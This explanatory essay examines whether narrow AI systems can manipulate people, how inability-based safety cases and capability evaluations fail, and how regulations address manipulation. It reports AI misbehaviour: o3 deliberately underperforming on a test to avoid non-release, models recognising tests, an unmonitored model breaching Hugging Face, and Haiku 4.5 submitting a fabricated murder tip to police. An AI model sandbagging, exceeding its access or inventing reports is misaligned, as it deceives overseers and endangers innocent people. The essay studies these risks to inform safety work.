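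Repeating the campaign may not help much. If each of ten messages independently moved one person in 1,000, they would move about 995,000 different people in total, but if the same susceptible people responded every time, the total would still be 100,000. People also get used to tricks. Reportedly, 44% of the people who saw the first web banner advertisement, in 1994, clicked on it, whereas typically well under 1% click on today's banners.

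These limits protect people's opinions better than their savings. Someone who sends money to a fraudster has lost it even if they recognize the fraud the next day, and a vote counts even if the voter regrets it a week later. Rival campaigns cancel out only when they push in opposite directions, whereas two gambling apps competing for the same customer both take his money.

### Why the public is hard to move

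In *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2020) argues that people are much less gullible than most theories of manipulation assume. He holds that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, including those of religious leaders, politicians and advertisers. Part of his explanation is that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. People can therefore safely be open to what others tell them only because they also check it.

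In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Mercier said that the limit on propaganda is attention. Hiring someone to write an opinion piece costs a few thousand dollars, but getting more than a few hundred people to read it on Facebook costs far more. Software that writes a thousand more articles doesn't get them read. Honest writers can use the same software, and if slick falsehoods became common, people would learn to ignore them.

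Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, apply this to AI-generated falsehoods. Most people in rich democracies see very little misinformation, and those who see a lot tend to seek it out. If misinformation made up 2% of what people read, and AI made it 50% more appealing but changed nothing else, its share would rise only to about 3%. They estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for AI's overall effect to favor misinformation.

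Evidence from elections supports the same conclusion. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) conclude that traditional influences mattered more than AI in the 2024 elections. They cite an analysis of 49 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months, and they describe the impact as minimal.

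That last result is less reassuring than it sounds. The ads opposed Donald Trump, and they raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden, or four people in 1,000. That is four times the rate in the calculation above. It took hundreds of ads per person, and a rival could have cancelled out the effect, but an effect this small could still change the winner of a close election.

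Other researchers dispute the broader conclusion. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reject the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it doesn't affect behaviour. Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* notes that one issue of *Nature* carried an article calling misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people think and another describing exposure to it as "low". Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI caused no widespread catastrophe in 2024 but warn against mistaking this for stability.

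Mercier's point about attention also applies less well to systems that people already use for hours a day, such as feeds and companion chatbots, because they don't first have to win people's attention as a propagandist does. Mercier accepts that opinions can change greatly when people discuss an issue for years with others they trust, as happened with gay marriage. He also thinks a brilliant philosopher would persuade far more readers by talking to each of them. He doubted that anyone could do this on a large scale because people have so little time, but some people now spend hours talking to chatbots. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier called the idea of chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them "entirely speculative" and set it aside.

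They also say that their evidence comes mainly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country. UN investigators reported the next year that people had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya, and Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop this. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the ranking algorithms had spread the hatred further. If so, a narrow system contributed to an atrocity, but nobody has measured how much. The army had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook arrived, and it planned and carried out the expulsions itself.

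### A few well-placed people

Someone who wants power may not need to persuade the public. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about AI far more capable than any narrow system, suggests that such an AI could win over a few ambitious people and help them gain power, or persuade the head of an AI company. The findings about mass advertising are of little use in judging whether this would work, because lobbying one minister for a year is a different task from campaigning to a million voters.

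The essay also reports a friend's objection that society, unlike a computer, doesn't get hacked from one minute to the next, because others notice and push back when someone starts gaining power in a strange new way. A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* adds that AI advisers would probably resemble human technical experts, who influence politicians but rarely decide for them.

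A narrow system would also have trouble manipulating a country's defence minister. Systems that find what works by trial and error need many attempts and must be able to survive failures, but there is only one minister, who might never answer again after one clumsy approach.

An organisation with many employees is easier to exploit. If 1,000 employees each have an independent 1% chance of clicking on a fraudulent link, the chance that at least one will click is 99.996%. A program that tests email subject lines could raise the click rate without knowing anything about the organisation. But someone would still have to know how to use a password stolen through the link.

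### What a takeover would still need

A narrow system that exploits people could do grave harm by itself, but taking control of a society requires other abilities, including planning. The notification app only picks the message that more people open, and even a recommender trained on long-run engagement only picks what will increase engagement over time. Neither can work out that taking control would require, for example, the army's support.

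Someone who seizes a country also has to act across domains, by raising money, winning over officers, controlling courts and broadcasters, and responding when opponents fight back. A feed ranker can affect what people read about these efforts, but it can't carry them out.

A ranker also does nothing to resist when engineers retrain it or switch it off, though people may resist on its behalf. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who were attached to it protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. GPT-4o was a general model, but people could become just as attached to a narrower companion. Companies defend their products too. In March 2024 TikTok urged its users to phone Congress about a bill that could ban the app. Users flooded Congress with calls, but the House passed the bill by 352 votes to 65.

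A human user can supply the planning and the other skills. Narrow tools could then help a dictator even if they persuade nobody. Human Rights Watch reported in 2018 that police in Xinjiang, in western China, used a system that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources to flag people as suspicious. It also reported that police detained some of those people and sent them to political education camps. Such a system can do grave harm without exploiting any psychological weakness.

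A more general AI system could also direct narrow tools. It might use a recommender's predictions to find lonely or angry people, have a chatbot talk to them, and support those who gained influence. The recommender would still only predict clicks, and the general system would need much less insight into people than if it had to find the lonely or angry ones by itself.

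## Can safety be judged by what a system cannot do?

It is obvious without testing that a feed ranker can't plan a coup. Other inabilities are less obvious, and a developer has to judge them before releasing a system. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts this method to AI and describes four kinds of argument: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy although it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers support the judgement that its risks are acceptable.

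Inability is the simplest argument for safety, because the developer doesn't have to show that the system has good aims or that its safeguards work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases for the most advanced models would rely on inability, and that developers would need other arguments once models crossed dangerous thresholds. In cybersecurity, that point came about two years later. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

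The argument might hold longer for narrow and weak systems, because many of them will never become very capable. Whether it protects people from exploitation depends on how well developers can carry out each step.

### Four steps and a good example

An inability argument goes like this.

1. Name the harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
2. Name a capability that the harm requires.
3. Test the system for that capability.
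4. Show that the system falls short, with some margin for error.

The argument that narrow systems are harmless has the same form. It depends on their being unable to model human psychology, but that inability is inferred from their narrowness rather than tested.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), describes how a developer can argue that a system is unable to carry out cyberattacks. The developer describes how an attack might happen and chooses proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for parts of the attack. The developer then decides on the test conditions and connects the results to the main claim through a series of narrower claims. The argument works best when a proxy task is easier than the real attack, because a model that can't break into a poorly defended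 practice network probably can't break into a bank's network.

Anthropic made an inability argument when it released Claude Haiku 4.5, its latest small model, in October 2025. It applied lighter safeguards than it did to its larger models because tests had found that Haiku posed only a limited risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Judging safety by what a system cannot do works well for weapons because making one takes many steps. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to release. If a novice needs a model's help at every stage, and the model has an independent 50% chance of giving good enough help at each, the novice would get through all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Experts can also check a model's answers against known facts without anyone building a weapon.

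Exploiting people is different in both respects. A fraudulent chatbot can fail with 999 people and profit from the thousandth, so testers would have to rule out even rare successes. Suppose they let a chatbot talk to 300 volunteers and it harms none of them. A chatbot that harms 1% of people would still produce this result about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The test therefore can't confidently rule out a rate slightly below 1%, which would mean nearly 100,000 people harmed among 10 million users.

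The volunteers are also less vulnerable than the people most at risk. Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot could talk a gambling addict into emptying his bank account, so they mostly study ordinary adults, briefly and for small stakes. This makes the proxy task harder than the real one, so a system that fails to exploit the volunteers might still exploit the addict.

### How inability arguments fail

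An evaluator who thinks manipulation requires theory of mind will test for theory of mind. RaCaS, the click-counting program from 2025, would fail any such test, but it still steered people's choices. A program that only sends prewritten farewells would also fail, though similar farewells kept people talking to a companion chatbot. In both cases the evaluator would be right that the system lacked theory of mind, but the system wouldn't need it to influence people.

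Even when testers look for the right capability, they may not bring out a system's best performance. Trying to do so is called elicitation, and OpenAI treats the result of any single round as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google's policy for severe risks from its most advanced models, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), notes that other people may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than Google put into assessing the risk. The problem may be getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

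During testing in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. In effect, OpenAI relied on an inability argument without writing it down. It now requires monitoring when it uses reinforcement learning to train models at or above a certain level of capability, which takes about 20% more computation.

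A model may also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model deliberately got some answers wrong on a chemistry test after reading that it would not be released if it scored too well. The researchers had set up the situation, so the case shows that a model can sandbag but not how often models do so in ordinary tests.

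Small models can recognise tests too. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety report on Haiku 4.5, which covers scenarios meant to tempt the model into blackmail and other serious crimes. The model often wrote that the scenarios looked like tests, so Anthropic doubted that the results represented the model's behaviour in real situations and did not publish them in full. A model has to recognise a test before it can sandbag, but these results aren't evidence of sandbagging, because the scenarios measured what the model tends to do and not what it can do.

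Most narrow systems can't recognise a test by themselves, but their makers can program them to do it. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected an official test. Sandbagging is therefore a greater concern for a regulator who has to rely on a developer's own tests of a feed ranker than for an honest developer, who has little reason to worry about it.

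A test showing that a system cannot do something applies only to the system tested. Adding a search tool later could invalidate the result, even for models with as little knowledge of biological weapons as those of O'Brien and colleagues, and further training can invalidate it too. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a fine-tuned model (one given some extra training) ordinarily needs no new safety measures if the original was below the relevant threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, according to Fortune (2025).

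Even a rule that catches every increase in capability would miss a model becoming more inclined to manipulate people. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users mainly changed what the model tended to do. GPT-4o could already write flattery, so a developer checking only for new abilities would have had no reason to stop the update.

Testing systems one at a time can also miss what they do in combination. The small Llama model in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, for example, was much more persuasive when a second program chose among its replies. A lender could connect a program that predicts who is short of money, a chatbot that offers loans and a bandit algorithm that picks the wording. Each might pass a test for manipulation on its own. Clymer and colleagues want developers to assess the risks from interacting systems as well as from each system alone.

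Finally, some harm depends on how many people a system reaches and hardly at all on its skill. In the 2026 experiment on X, turning on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions only slightly. Such a small effect on one person wouldn't be worrying, but X has hundreds of millions of users. A test of what a system can do to one person doesn't account for the system's reach, so the developer has to multiply the result by the number of users.

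### A false tip from a small model

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder without being asked to. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's account, the model was in an automated test where it made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

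One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Haiku wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time. The website gave no description of the killer.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only in October, when Anthropic told them, and called the delay "unacceptable". They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than hacking incidents it had reported earlier.

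Haiku gained nothing from the tip and there is no sign that anyone acted on it, so this wasn't exploitation. But a false tip that got past the spam filter could have sent detectives after an innocent person. Producing one took access to a form and the ability to write a plausible sentence. Evaluators don't usually test for that ability, since every chatbot has it.

Anthropic's argument about Haiku and weapons, even if sound, had no bearing on this incident. Either a rule against submitting forms or the lack of a live internet connection would have prevented the tip. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

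OpenAI lists a similar safeguard in its framework, under which a model can't do harm because it lacks the necessary permissions or output channels. Although a claim that a model lacks this access holds only until someone adds a connection, it is often easier to check than a claim about skill, because an engineer can list a system's connections but not everything it might write.

### Compute and other stand-ins

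Testing every system for every harm would be very expensive, so lawmakers often use a stand-in for capability. The usual one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a language model, a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training text

Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. The European Union (EU) applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ training operations, and a California law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Llama 3 8B, which learned to target a few users in Williams and colleagues' experiment, falls below the EU's threshold by a factor of about 14 and California's by a factor of about 140. The networks that steered people between two squares are many orders of magnitude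 smaller still.

Compute isn't a reliable guide even to general ability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Our World in Data gives an estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model, and notes that about half of the notable models in the underlying database have no figure. A regulator who relies on a compute threshold may therefore not know which models exceed it.

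Anthropic has changed its position because of this. It had supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for the California law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the higher threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶.

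OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss instead. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who considers this much better than compute because developers are getting more out of each operation. But these limits would not catch manipulation that a model learns after pretraining. As Kaplan points out, the loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning, which is when developers train models for users' approval. Two copies of a chatbot could have the same pretraining loss even if only one had learned to flatter.

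General benchmarks have a similar weakness, and even standard tests for flattery did not detect what Williams and colleagues' chatbot had learned. Finding out whether a system manipulates people requires measuring manipulation directly.

Google DeepMind (2026) has tried to measure AI manipulation with human participants. The researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to use no AI, talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or talk to a model without such instructions. Afterwards, the researchers measure people's attitudes again, along with their behaviour. They assess both efficacy, which is how well manipulation works, and propensity, which is how readily the model attempts it.

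Safety depends on how often a system attempts manipulation as well as how skilled it is, because a clumsy system that tries often can do more harm than a skilled one that rarely tries. Suppose one chatbot attempts manipulation in 1% of conversations and succeeds in half of those attempts, so it manipulates users in 0.5% of conversations. Another attempts it in 60% of conversations and succeeds 5% of the time, so it manipulates users in 3%. A threshold based on skill alone would flag the first chatbot, even though the second manipulates users six times as often.

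### Rules that start from capability

Google, unusually, has a capability threshold for manipulation. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to write a safety case and decide that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

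Google considers a model acceptable to release if it is below all of the company's thresholds, for manipulation and for other dangers, because such a model shouldn't have the abilities needed to cause severe harm. This is an inability argument stated as a general rule. Google calls the manipulation threshold exploratory and says research on the subject is at an early stage. It also recommends only moderate security for models that reach the threshold, arguing that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Google's own governance bodies decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

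OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025. Its first framework, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a borderline "medium" risk for persuasion and "low" in the other categories. To be on the revised list, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

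OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without saying which ones it failed. It would plausibly fail at least two, because propaganda and fraud are not new and their harm usually builds up slowly enough for people to respond. OpenAI says it handles persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. Some critics objected to the removal. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting the whole framework, mainly because of Astra's hacking abilities.

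The EU's AI Act makes some capability rules compulsory. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can try to show that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add smaller models based on criteria such as their number of users. The developer of such a model has to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. From August 2026, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

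In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess. By signing it, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation in Europe, three months after removing persuasion from its own list.

The case for rules like these is that they apply before anyone is hurt. Nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose chatbot, and a company can't recall a model once its weights are public. Only a few companies build the largest models, so regulators can examine each one closely. Such rules also leave small developers alone, which is an advantage if small systems are harmless, but otherwise means that dangerous systems go unregulated.

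### Rules that start from use

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, however capable the system is. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

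The Article 5 bans have applied since February 2025. The maximum fine is 7% of a company's worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on large models. National authorities enforce the bans, but many countries had not appointed theirs by the August 2025 deadline.

The two approaches cover quite different systems.

| System | Threshold like Google's | EU duties for the largest models | Article 5 |
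|---|---|---|---|
| Notification app with a simple tally | No | No | Only if significant harm is likely |
| Small chatbot trained on users' approval | Probably not | No | Only if significant harm is likely |
| Very capable chatbot that nobody has misused | Yes, if persuasive enough | Yes | Probably not |

Article 5 suits narrow systems because regulators can apply it without settling whether a program understands people. If a loan app pushes people with debts into ruinous borrowing, it makes no legal difference whether the app uses a model of their mental states or a table of their clicks. A ban on certain uses also leaves developers free to build very capable systems for harmless purposes, such as designing proteins.

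Its main difficulty is that an authority has to prove that the system impaired people's decisions and that significant harm followed or was likely to. As with recommender systems, this requires working out what people would have done otherwise, and the company holds most of the data. The notification app would probably still be allowed, since a few minutes of lost sleep is hardly significant harm to any one person, even if the total across millions of users is large. A ban is also hard to enforce against a use that nobody outside the company knows about, whereas a threshold at least requires the developer to check whether the system crosses it.

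Under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including those from their recommender systems, and must offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. These duties apply because of a platform's reach, however simple its ranking program is. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law through addictive design, citing its infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations.
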